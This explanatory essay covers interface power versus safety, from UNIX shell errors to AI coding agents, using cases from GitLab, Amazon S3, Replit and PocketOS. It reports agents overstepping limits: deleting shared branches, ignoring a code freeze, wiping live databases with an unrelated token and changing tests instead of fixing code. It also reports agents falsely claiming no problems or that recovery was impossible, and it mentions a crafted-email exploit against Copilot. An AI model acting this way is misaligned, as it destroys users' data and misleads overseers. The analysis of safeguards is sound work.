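# Interface design and the trade-off between power and safety in AI-assisted tools

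## Errors, power and reversibility in tools

A software tool's interface determines how much a person can change with one instruction and how much they can do to correct a mistake. Designers have had to trade one against the other since the days of typed commands. The same trade-off now applies to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions through other programs. Most of the safeguards for agents, such as permission rules, confirmation prompts, stop buttons and undo, come from older software.

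Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". Anthropic adapted the case from an internal incident log, so the details come only from the company. In Git, a widely used system for tracking versions of code, a branch is a named line of work. A project usually has local branches on the programmer's own machine and remote branches on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the local branches.

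The user meant no harm, the command was correctly typed, and tidying up is a sensible request. Even so, the user's colleagues could have lost work that the user may never have had in mind.

### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself produces text and cannot delete a branch or anything else. To act, it needs a harness, which is the program around the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, describe the harness as the software layer between the model and its environment. Their definition excludes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and whatever the agent is working on, such as a company's code.

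The two parts work in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is structured text requesting one action, such as editing a file or running a command. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, carries it out if the rules allow, and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces another call, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the work the same way, with all the reasoning in the model and all the execution in the harness.

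A tool call is only a proposal until the harness runs it, so a safety control that has to hold every time belongs in the harness. An instruction such as "never delete remote branches" in the text the model reads may well influence the next call, but it does not block one. Gertler and colleagues also distinguish guidance shown to the model from rules that software enforces.

One of the broadest tools for a coding agent is the shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. The shell runs each command with the user's own permissions, so a command can delete anything the user is allowed to delete. This is true whether a person or a model wrote the command.

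### Power, ease of use and blast radius

The power of an interface is the amount of change one instruction can cause. Dragging a single file to the bin is a low-power instruction, while a shell command with a filename pattern can remove ten thousand files. Ease of use is how little effort people need to learn the interface and give the instruction. An interface can have either property without the other.

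When2meet, a website for scheduling meetings, is easy to use but has little power. Users drag the mouse across a grid to mark the hours when they are free. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, from a course on interface design, describes the site as quick to learn but unsafe. In one group, half the members marked the hours when they were busy instead. The group had to start scheduling over, but the error did no other damage because the grid controls nothing else.

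The Soviet spacecraft Phobos 1 was lost on its way to Mars in 1988 after a ground controller left one letter out of a series of digital commands. The shortened code set off a test sequence meant only for use on the ground, and the craft went into a tumble from which it never recovered. *Science* magazine put this down to "malignant bad luck". Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, asked why nobody called it bad design, since the command language let such a small error do so much. Hardly anyone would call such a language easy to use, but it was extremely powerful.

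An agent combines the two properties. A sentence of plain English is about as easy as an instruction can be, and in the branch case an instruction of at most five words was enough to cause a bulk deletion on a shared server.

Giving tools less power is not clearly the solution, because it makes errors smaller but more numerous. A tool that deletes one branch at a time needs two hundred instructions to clear two hundred branches, and each instruction is another chance to pick the wrong branch. People also lose the benefit of a more powerful tool whenever their instruction was right, which is most of the time.

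Programmers call everything that a single action can alter or expose its blast radius. The radius depends on where a command runs and with whose rights, so the same delete command has a tiny blast radius in a scratch folder and a large one on a team's server. The definition includes exposure because an action can do harm without changing any files, for instance by sending a password to an outside service. Anthropic lists misjudged blast radius as a separate cause of dangerous actions, as when an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy or somebody else's branch for its own.

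### Slips, mistakes and what a confirmation can catch

Psychologists use the word "mistake" more narrowly than everyday English, where it covers any error. The narrower meaning is useful because it predicts which safeguards will work. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defined a slip as the performance of an action that the person did not intend. The intention is fine but the execution goes wrong, as when someone means to delete one folder but mistypes the path and deletes another. In a mistake, the intention is wrong, as when someone deletes a folder on purpose because they falsely believe that nobody uses it.

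Norman developed the classification of errors into slips and mistakes with the British psychologist James Reason, and he restates it in *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013). Reason gave memory failures their own name, lapses, whereas Norman counts forgetting a step in the procedure as a slip and forgetting the goal as a mistake.

A confirmation prompt can help with slips because, according to Norman's 1981 paper, a person detects a slip only by noticing a gap between what they meant and what they did. If a user wants to delete the folder drafts-2015 but types drafts-2025, a prompt that shows the folder's name gives them a second chance to notice the wrong year.

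Now suppose the user means to delete drafts-2015 and types the name correctly, but is wrong to think the drafts are no longer needed. The prompt shows the folder they intended to delete, so they will confirm the mistake even if they read carefully. Repeating the prompt or enlarging its text won't help. A prompt could help only by supplying a fact that bears on the false belief, such as that a colleague opened the folder yesterday.

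(Slips get through confirmations too. As the MIT lecture notes point out, people who meet the same dialog at every deletion learn to press OK as part of deleting.)

UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) treats the false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 as a mistake, not a slip, from the point of view of the employee who sent it. The alert software required confirmation, but it used the same sequence and wording for drills and real alerts, and it let one employee both issue and confirm an alert. The US Federal Communications Commission criticised both design choices. Using the same sequence for drills and real alerts invites slips. Letting one employee issue and confirm an alert makes mistakes harder to catch, because the employee confirms it under the same false belief that led to issuing it. A second person might not have shared that belief.

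With an agent, the user has the intention and the agent takes the action, which changes what a confirmation can do. Suppose the user in the branch case wanted only local branches deleted. The agent's error is a mistake, because the command followed the model's plan and the plan was wrong. To the user it looks like a slip, because their intention was right but the action about to happen is not the one they meant. A confirmation therefore has a fair chance of catching the error, if the prompt makes clear that the branches are on the shared server and the user can understand what it shows.

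The problem is harder when the user never decided which branches they meant. Norman's description error is similar, and occurs when someone specifies an intention too loosely to single out its target. In his example, a person throws a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, since both are open containers that fit the description. "Old branches" is also a loose description, and a user with nothing more definite in mind has little to compare the confirmation prompt with.

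### Four points at which to limit harm

Designers can limit the harm from a wrong instruction before the action, at the action, while it runs, and afterwards.

Permissions apply before an action runs. Gertler and colleagues describe a permission model that sorts actions into those that run automatically, those that need the user's approval and those that the harness prohibits. They distinguish it from the sandbox, which limits the files, programs and networks a command can reach, because either can fail while the other works. For example, an agent can destroy the wrong thing inside a working sandbox. Permissions are useful against mistakes because a rule against deleting remote branches would have stopped the command in Anthropic's case, whatever the user or the model believed at the time. But somebody has to think of the rule in advance, and it also blocks deletions the user wants.

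A confirmation comes later and can be more specific, because it shows a particular command and its target to someone who knows what the task was. Its value depends on whether that person is paying attention and understands the situation correctly. A second model can also approve or block actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces this arrangement for new sessions on several of the company's plans.

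Once an action is running, the only option left is to interrupt it. According to the MIT notes, every long operation should have a Cancel button beside its progress bar. Deleting a branch takes only a moment, so a Cancel button does little to stop that one command. It could help more after the agent lists the remote branches and before it deletes them, if the user was watching and understood what the list was for. Stopping a bulk deletion partway leaves some branches deleted, and the user then has to find out which ones.

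Undo requires the least from users because they don't have to foresee an error or spot it in time. It works for both slips and mistakes, since by the time users reach for undo they already know something is wrong. List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* recommends undo over warnings, and the MIT notes agree that reversibility is generally better than confirmation, except for significant actions that nobody can reverse. That exception applies to many of the actions of an agent that can send messages, spend money and delete shared data.

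### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

Whether an action can be undone depends on what it did to the world. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies an agent's actions on this basis, using terms from database theory.

- An action is **reversible** if some second action exactly cancels it, so that doing one and then the other leaves everything as it was. Creating a file is reversible: the user deletes it again.
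- It is **compensable** if nothing cancels it exactly but a further action, a compensating action, leads to an acceptable state. A traveller who has booked a ticket can cancel it for a fee. The fee is gone, and the traveller is otherwise back at the start.
- It is **irreversible** if no compensation exists, or only at a prohibitive cost. Deleting the only copy of a photograph is irreversible.

Actions that merely read, such as opening a file, need no undoing and form a class of their own.

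The file and the photograph show that a command's name does not determine its class. Deleting something reverses its creation, but a deletion can be reversed only if someone has kept the contents. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. The person or agent who acted must already have the right to write that state back without anyone else's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

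Anthropic calls the deletion of the remote branches irreversible, but under these requirements that depends on whether a copy survives and who can restore it. Git gives each programmer a copy of the project's history, so a colleague's machine may still hold the lost work, and someone with access to the server can then put the branch back. That takes another person's help, which rules out exact restoration in Waghmare and Sufi's sense. In their five-level scheme, this situation is "hard to recover", which falls between compensable and irreversible. If nobody has a copy, the branch is permanently lost. If the harness had saved each branch before deleting it, and the user had the right to restore it, the same command would have been reversible, at least until a colleague acted on the branch's absence.

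The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because no backup can erase what a reader has learned. Which view is right depends on the email, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but does nothing for a leaked password. When an action has several effects, Waghmare and Sufi classify it by the least recoverable one, which seems safer when a tool cannot predict which effect will matter.

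Reversibility is separate from severity. A compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, while sending a birthday greeting a day early is irreversible but trivial.

Zhai and colleagues conclude from their classes of actions that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, someone has to bear the burden of compensating for it. If the action was irreversible, such as a settled payment, the user cannot have everything they wanted. Better planning afterwards changes neither fact. A better model may take fewer wrong actions, but it cannot make a given action easier to reverse. That requires changing the tools, such as by adding a cancellation command to a booking system, or reordering the work so that irreversible steps come last.

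## Why command lines are both powerful and easy to misuse

A coding agent does much of its work through the shell, and today's shells descend from those of UNIX, the operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Programmers designed UNIX for other programmers and made it easy to build a large action out of small parts. The features that allow this also let small errors do a lot of damage.

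### Where the power comes from

Most UNIX programs do one small job, and the shell can chain them so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. One program lists files, another keeps the names containing "2015", and a third deletes the files with those names. Nobody had to write a program for deleting files from 2015. But the third program has no information about how the list was made, so if the filter also lets through "invoice-12015", that file is deleted too.

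Wildcards let one word stand for many filenames. For example, `paper*` matches every filename that begins with "paper". The shell replaces the pattern with the matching names before it starts the program, so `rm`, the program that removes files, receives only a list of names. It has no way to detect whether the user typed each name or used a pattern that happened to match thousands of files. The user doesn't see the list unless they ask for it.

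A recursive command acts on a folder and everything inside it, at any depth, so deleting a folder with three million files takes no more typing than deleting one with three.

Scripts are files of commands that the shell runs in order. They repeat a procedure exactly, including any errors in it, often with nobody watching. Programmers can also write commands whose targets are filled in when the script runs. Suppose a script contains `rm -rf "$TARGET"/*`, which deletes the contents of the folder that TARGET stands for. If an earlier step fails and leaves TARGET empty, the shell reads the target as `/*`, meaning everything at the top level of the disk. The widely used GNU version of `rm` refuses by default to delete `/` itself, but this check doesn't help here, because the shell has already turned `/*` into a list of ordinary folder names.

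### One stray space

A user has a folder called `drafts`, which contains three subfolders: `old-1`, `old-2` and `final`. They want to delete the two old ones, and the right command is:

`rm -rf drafts/old*`

The letter r makes the deletion recursive. The letter f turns off questions, along with complaints about files that don't exist. Now suppose the user hits the space bar after the slash:

`rm -rf drafts/ old*`

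The shell splits a command at its spaces, so the command now has two targets instead of one: the whole `drafts` folder and anything in the current folder whose name begins with "old". It deletes `drafts` and all three subfolders, including `final`.

If a user runs `rm -f old*` in a folder where nothing begins with "old", they get no warning that something has gone wrong. Bash, the usual shell on Linux, passes the unmatched pattern to `rm` as though it were a filename. No file has that name, which would normally produce an error message, but the `f` option suppresses it. The user sees an empty prompt, just as they would after a successful deletion.

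Zsh, the default shell on Macs since 2019, treats the same line differently. With its standard settings, it prints an error when a pattern matches nothing and never starts `rm`, so the drafts survive. This protection is a side effect of how zsh handles unmatched patterns, and it disappears if the current folder contains an unrelated file called `old-photos` that matches the pattern.

Neither shell can identify the stray space as an error, because both lines are valid commands. In a terse language, many single-keystroke typos produce other valid commands, some with drastic effects. rguillemette (2021), a blogger who had edited his list of scheduled jobs hundreds of times, describes typing `crontab -r`, which deletes the list, instead of `crontab -e`, which opens it for editing. The two letters are next to each other on the keyboard, and the program deleted dozens of jobs without warning. He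 had no backup, but his system administrator did.

### Norman's complaint and the case for silence

Norman had also lost a directory by typing an extra space, after twenty years of heavy computer use. He wrote about it in *The Truth about Unix* (1981), a draft that reached UNIX mailing lists that August. According to a notice on one of those lists, *Important article about UNIX* (gwyn, 1981), the trade magazine *Datamation* published the article in November as "The Trouble with UNIX", alongside a rebuttal by Mike Lesk.

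Norman's example was typing `rm paper *` instead of `rm paper*`. The extra space makes the command remove every ordinary file in the directory. He also complained that command names gave little idea of what the commands did. For example, people used `cat`, short for "concatenate", to display a file. The copy and move commands overwrote existing files without warning. Another complaint was `dsw`, a cleanup program that asked for a yes or no about each file in a directory. "Yes" meant delete, so a user who thought "yes, I'd better keep that one" and answered yes would delete the file.

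The most relevant fault here is that UNIX programs usually printed nothing when all was well, so users couldn't tell what state the system was in. The standard text editor, `ed`, displayed nothing when it started or when it entered append mode, in which everything typed goes into the document. People who forgot which mode they were in typed commands into their text. If they then quit without saving, `ed` closed without warning, and they could lose an hour's work.

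Norman admired the shell and was not asking for a weaker system. He used its flexibility to change his own `rm` so that it moved files to a directory named "deleted" and removed them only when he logged off.

In replies on the mailing list, a correspondent at Berkeley objected that Norman was blaming UNIX for faults that newer versions had already fixed. Nowicki (1981), in *Misunderstanding about Unix*, argued that the basic commands were meant to be simple and powerful so that others could build friendlier layers on top. He mentioned two Stanford students who had built a shell with help, command completion and a way to undelete files, but he also admitted that users everywhere were having to reinvent the same improvements.

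In the same run of messages, another subscriber, James Jones, liked Norman's article but raised a problem with the obvious remedy. He wanted to write a program that would save all mail from one person and delete the rest, but the mail program was hard to automate because it was designed for a person to respond to what it displayed. Some people defend silent programs for this reason, since stopping to ask "are you sure?" makes a program safer for people but harder for other programs to use.

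Power and safety do conflict on the command line, but less than they seem to, because a program can check whether its input comes from a terminal or another program and behave differently in each case. Many modern commands do this.

In *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), Norman later derived design rules from the different kinds of slip. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* lists them, and they are easier to follow when each has a command-line example.

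| Kind of slip | Example at a command line | Design rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mode error: the right input for a different state of the system | Typing a command while the editor is in append mode | Give better feedback about the current state |
| Description error: an intention too loose to single out its target | Using the wrong one of two windows that look alike | Configure the system better, for instance by making the windows look different |
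| Capture error: a habit takes over from a similar but rarer action | Adding `-rf` out of habit when deleting one file | Avoid command sequences that overlap |
| Activation error: part of the intention fades from memory | Stopping a service to copy its data, then forgetting to restart it | Provide reminders |

Norman also wanted commands to be consistent, and he told designers to expect errors anyway and make systems insensitive to them. His altered `rm` made the stray space less damaging but did not prevent it.

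### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) gives a more general account of what makes an interface hard to use, based on two gaps between a person and a system. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know, namely whether they got what they wanted.

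Their example of the second gulf is a tank filling with water. An operator wants to control how fast the level rises, but the gauge shows only the current level. The operator can calculate the rate by reading the gauge repeatedly, but a gauge that showed the rate would spare them the work.

The user with the drafts folder has to cross both gulfs. They have to translate "Get rid of the old drafts" into an option, a path and a pattern, with spaces in the right places. The command then prints nothing, so the only way to learn what happened is to type another command that lists the remaining files. Someone who doesn't suspect an error has little reason to do that.

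Practice makes the gulfs between a user's intentions and the interface easier to cross, but it doesn't narrow them. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of the text editor `vi` who thinks "delete that word" and finds that his fingers have typed the command. To him, nothing could be more direct. They attribute this feeling to his practice, not to the editor's design. An expert's sense of control is therefore weak evidence that an interface is safe, because someone who has typed `crontab -e` hundreds of times can just as automatically type `crontab -r`.

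### Direct manipulation and its limits

The main alternative to the command line was to put the objects on the screen and let people act on them. *Direct Manipulation* (Shneiderman, 1983) named this style and set out its principles. The object of interest stays visible, and people use physical actions, such as pointing and dragging, instead of a command syntax. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect shows immediately. Shneiderman's favourite example was driving, in which the driver turns the wheel, watches the road and adjusts. With a command line, the driver would have to type LEFT 30 DEGREES and then enter a second command to find out where the car had gone.

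This narrows both gulfs. A user who selects two folders with a mouse sees which two are highlighted before deleting them, and can't select the wrong ones by mistyping a space character. Some errors become impossible because, as Hutchins and colleagues note, nobody can point at an object that doesn't exist.

Much of Shneiderman's evidence was enthusiastic reports from users, but he also cited a 1980 Stanford dissertation by Teresa Roberts. Roberts found that people using full-screen editors took about half as long overall as people using editors that showed one line at a time. That is a large effect, but editing speed is weak evidence of how much damage an error does.

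Shneiderman conceded that users have to learn what icons mean, and that a picture can suggest operations the system doesn't allow. He also noted that graphics take up space, so an experienced user may prefer a list of fifty document names to ten icons. In his own experiments, programmers who had a detailed flowchart understood and corrected programs no better than those who had only the code.

Hutchins and colleagues observed that pointing works for the thing in front of the user but is a poor way to refer to a class of things, such as every file over a certain size that nobody has opened for a year. A description does that easily. They also thought scripts were better for repetitive work, and symbols were sometimes better where precision matters. Norman raised a similar problem of scale in Computerworld's *GUI now too complex*, where he said that making everything visible had suited an early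 Macintosh with about fifty files but no longer worked.

Direct manipulation is safer partly because it is less powerful. Graphical programs recover some of that power with features such as "select all", which also make large errors possible again.

### What the studies of the 1980s measured

In the best-known comparison of interface styles, *User Performance with Command, Menu, and Iconic Interfaces* (1985), John Whiteside and colleagues at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation tested 76 people with varying computer experience on seven systems that used typed commands, menus or icons. People performed much better on some systems than on others, but interface style did not explain the differences, and the study did not find that graphical interfaces were better. The researchers credited careful design. They found problems with feedback, help and navigation in all three styles.

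The study compared seven products across three interface styles, so it could not separate the effect of style from other differences between the products. It may have compared a well-made command system with a clumsy graphical one. It is still good evidence against assuming that icons solve the problem. It does not show which style is safer, because a system that lets people finish tasks quickly may still allow a rare but disastrous deletion.

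Commands can also be made to fit people. Good, Whiteside and colleagues asked 67 novices to handle email by typing whatever commands seemed natural, with no help, menus or instructions. A hidden operator stepped in when the software couldn't interpret a command, and the researchers kept revising the software to accept what people had typed. The share of commands it recognised rose from 7 percent in the first version to 76 percent in the last.

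Accepting more phrasings makes a system much easier to use, but it may also make it less safe. When a system rejects a command, nothing happens to the user's files. The more phrasings it accepts, the more often it will run a badly chosen one instead of rejecting it.

Hanson, Kraut and Farber (1984), in *Interface Design and Multivariate Analysis of UNIX Command Use*, statistically analyzed the commands that UNIX users typed in their everyday work. Greenberg (2010), in *Using commands in UNIX*, re-examined their results with long-term records from another UNIX shell. He supported the statistics but found some of the conclusions misleading, because pooling everyone's commands hides how much individuals differ. A designer who protects only the commands that are common across a group may therefore miss those that a particular person relies on.

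Another weakness of logs as evidence about safety is that a count of rejected commands leaves out the errors that do the most harm. The stray-space deletion was valid and ran successfully, so it looks in the log like any other deletion.

Doane, Polson and Kintsch report in *Design Issues for Graphical UNIX User Interfaces* that UNIX users need more than five years of experience before they begin to compose new, complex commands fluently. The graphical interfaces being introduced for UNIX at the time did not directly help with this.

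### Why experts keep typing

The people who run the largest computer systems still do it largely with typed commands, partly because commands are fast. *Graphically Enhanced Keyboard Accelerators for GUIs* describes a controlled experiment with a keyboard method that added command-like shortcuts to a graphical program. The method was faster than choosing from menus, and participants strongly preferred it to all the mouse-based methods. However, according to the same paper, graphical interfaces are easier to learn and make errors easier to detect and correct.

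Command lines are also powerful because they are precise. A command can name a particular server, a date range and an exact set of files, while a mouse user would have to find and select each item by eye. A procedure saved as a script will also take the same steps each time it runs, which is not true of instructions for where to click.

Commands are text, and this matters more for safety than the command line's other strengths. A colleague can read a command before it runs and spot an error such as a stray space after a slash. The shell's history also keeps the command, so an investigator can later see exactly what the operator typed. A series of clicks usually leaves no record as easy to read. An organisation that never reviews its commands gets the danger of the command line without this advantage.

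### Two operator errors in 2017

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost part of its main database on 31 January 2017. According to its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*, a secondary copy of the database had fallen too far behind the primary to catch up, and an engineer tried to rebuild it with a copying program. The program appeared to hang because it printed nothing while it waited for the primary to begin sending data. The engineer suspected that leftover files were in the way and decided to wipe the secondary's data directory, but ran the deletion on the primary instead.

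They noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes. GitLab then found that its regular database backups had been failing because of mismatched software versions, and that its mail system had rejected the messages warning of the failures. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier. The company estimated that it had lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts created or changed after that copy was made, although the code in customers' repositories was safe.

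Wiping the wrong server was a slip, since the engineer meant to wipe the other one. The theory about leftover files was a separate mistaken belief, which would have been harmless on the secondary. A lack of feedback contributed to that belief, and Norman had complained of a similar lack of feedback 36 years earlier. The postmortem's remedies included command prompts that showed more clearly which machine an engineer was using, more frequent snapshots, monitoring of the backups and automatic tests of whether they could be restored.

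Amazon's case came four weeks later, on 28 February, and involved Amazon S3, which stores data for many websites and apps. According to the company's public summary of the disruption, an authorised employee was following an established procedure to investigate slow billing. The employee ran a command to remove a few servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed a much larger set. Two essential subsystems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. Amazon had not fully restarted them in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than expected. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal in the affected region.

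Amazon changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and will not take any subsystem below its minimum required capacity.

### Safeguards inside the command line

Some safeguards let users see what a command will do without making it less powerful. A dry run displays a command's effects without carrying them out. For example, `git clean` deletes files that Git isn't tracking, but with the option `-n` it only lists what it would delete. By default, it deletes nothing until the user adds an option to proceed. If a command has no dry run, users can put `echo` in front of it to check its targets. Typing `echo` before `rm -rf drafts/ old*` prints the targets after the shell has expanded them. If `drafts/` appears as a separate target, the user probably typed a space by mistake and would have deleted the whole directory.

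A preview can go out of date if somebody changes the files before the real command runs. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, addresses this by letting users save a plan and then apply that exact plan. If the recorded state of the servers has changed since then, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. Length is a harder problem, because few people will carefully read ten thousand lines of planned deletions. Showing the total first ("10,412 files in 3 folders") at least helps the user notice when the command would delete more than they expected.

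Typing a resource's name is a stronger form of confirmation than clicking OK, because it takes more thought and people soon click OK out of habit. GitHub, another site that hosts code, makes users type a repository's name before they delete it. But if the name is on the screen, the user can copy it without checking whether it is the right one. The check works better when the user has to supply the name from memory, because the system can then compare the target they have in mind with the actual one. A small Linux tool called molly-guard does this when someone connected remotely tries to shut down or restart a machine. It prompts for the machine's name and cancels the command if the answer is wrong. A similar check on deletions might well have saved GitLab's database, since an engineer who believed they were on the secondary would presumably have typed the secondary's name.

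Dry runs and typed names, like other confirmations, are much less effective against mistakes than against slips. Amazon's limits work against both because they don't depend on what the operator believes. Slower removal gives other people time to notice a problem, and the minimum capacity applies even if the operator is certain that the servers should be removed. But the tool also slows down an operator who is right and in a hurry. Amazon added these limits to the tool only after the outage, when it also began checking its other operational tools for similar gaps.

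## What changes when an AI agent writes the commands

Dry runs and typed names work because the user chose the command and can compare it with what they meant. An agent's user writes a sentence instead, and the model turns it into commands. The user no longer needs to know about options and wildcards, so the gulf of execution almost disappears. But the gulf of evaluation widens, because the user has to work out the effects of commands they didn't write and may never have seen.

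### From a sentence to its effects

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to "get this project building again". The project uses Rust, a programming language whose usual build command is `cargo build`.

The request doesn't specify, for example, whether the agent may upgrade the libraries the project relies on, delete a file that causes errors, or change settings elsewhere on the machine. The model has to guess, and the user can't see the guess until the agent acts on it.

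With an AI agent, the model picks the commands. The harness may show each one to the user, but the user has to infer why the model chose it. The user may also see a great many commands. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that one session can go through the agent loop hundreds of times.

Even a user who reads every command can't see what code it will run. `cargo build` compiles the project, but it also runs any build scripts that come with the libraries, and strangers wrote most of those. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a malicious library whose build script reads the user's SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other machines, and then changes the shell's startup settings. The approval prompt would show only an ordinary build command. Approving `python3 setup.py` carries a similar risk because it runs whatever the file contains.

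Programmers ran other people's code this way long before agents existed. But a programmer who adds a library by hand has at least chosen it, and may know something about its source. An agent can choose the library and run its code within a minute, while the user is doing something else.

The agent often can't see the effects either. The harness sends back the text a command printed, but a program doesn't have to print what it changed. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent erased a file and then said "No problems occurred".

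The same researchers tested this with eleven tiny projects in which a routine command also did hidden damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each let the damage happen in ten of the eleven. In the one project where Claude Code didn't, it decompiled the program (reconstructed readable code from the finished file) and asked the user before going ahead. In three projects, the damaging code was in plain view in a single short script, and both agents still ran it. The researchers designed the tasks to go wrong to test their own file system, so the results don't measure how often ordinary commands do hidden damage. They do suggest that an agent's decision to run a command is poor evidence that the command is safe.

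### What 290 public reports contain

Zhong and colleagues also gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

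The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrated attacks), and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They labelled the first 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work.

Their figures for impact cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row below leaves out reports that didn't give the relevant information.

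| What the researchers asked | What they found |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or altered files (44%), deleted them (39%), leaked secrets (17%) |
| Where was the harm? | Outside the project in 42% of reports |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing was wrong (68%), apologised (21%), made false statements (11%) |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately (83%), later (10%), never (8%) |
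| Could the user recover? | Easily (31%), with substantial effort (29%), only partly or not at all (40%) |

Overwriting was more common than deletion, so a user who watches only for `rm` will miss much of the damage. Some agents replaced working source files with placeholders or emptied files entirely. Harm outside the project is hard to prevent because agents often have good reasons to work there. For example, programs keep their settings in the user's home folder. One agent corrupted a settings file while installing a server and then deleted the file, along with every server configuration and access token in it.

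These percentages are not incident rates, because public reports don't show how many sessions went by without a problem. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports, more than any other harness, but it may have more users, or users who are more inclined to file reports on GitHub.

The percentages also depend on which incidents get reported. People who never notice a problem don't report it, so the 83% who noticed immediately is probably too high. The 8% who never noticed are in the data only because security researchers wrote up their cases. People who lose files for good have more reason to complain than people who get them back in a minute, so the 40% may also be too high. And because the study excluded destruction that users had asked for, we can't use it to estimate how often users' own mistakes cause losses.

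Nearly a quarter of the reports behind the table describe demonstrations rather than confirmed harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of agent failures, distinguishes between the two. In one record, researchers used a crafted email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry classes this as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. It doesn't give an incident rate because it includes only disclosed events.

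### How the model goes wrong

According to Zhong and colleagues, the model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, and failures in the harness contributed to 218. Many reports had several causes.

In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal. Some agents deleted files that the user had asked them to archive or rename. Others were told to fix a program that was failing its tests, but changed the tests instead. In 50 reports the model had the right goal but went too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

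From the agent's side, these are mistakes in Norman's sense. A smaller group of 27 reports looks more like slips. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell treats that character as the user's home folder unless the command marks it as plain text. The agent didn't mark it, so the shell deleted the home folder. A person could have made the same error, which resembles the stray space.

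### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build and run software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying it out and posting about his progress. His live database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", under which nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent also had written instructions to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). It ran database commands anyway and wiped the data. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had acted without authorisation and had "panicked" when it saw empty query results.

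In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit also told him he couldn't restore the data with a rollback because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

If Lemkin had believed the false claim and started again from nothing, a recoverable loss could have become permanent. The correct information was available in writing, in a description of Replit's rollback feature, quoted by The Stack, that includes database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged what the agent told him. A model can produce a false statement without intending to deceive, although Zhong and colleagues describe agents in cases like this as lying. Either way, users should check the recovery tools themselves before accepting an agent's claim that the data is gone.

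Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also said it was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. That suggests Replit had no such mode at the time, and that Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the agent.

### PocketOS, April 2026

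PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in an angry post before he knew whether anyone could recover it. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account a few days later. Both had a reason to blame somebody else, but they agree on the main events.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says he was running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a popular coding tool. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found login credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

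To do so, it needed an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway deleted the volume that held the live database. Crane said this took nine seconds.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane places it the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives the 24th. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday.

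The backups seemed to have been deleted along with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, the rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

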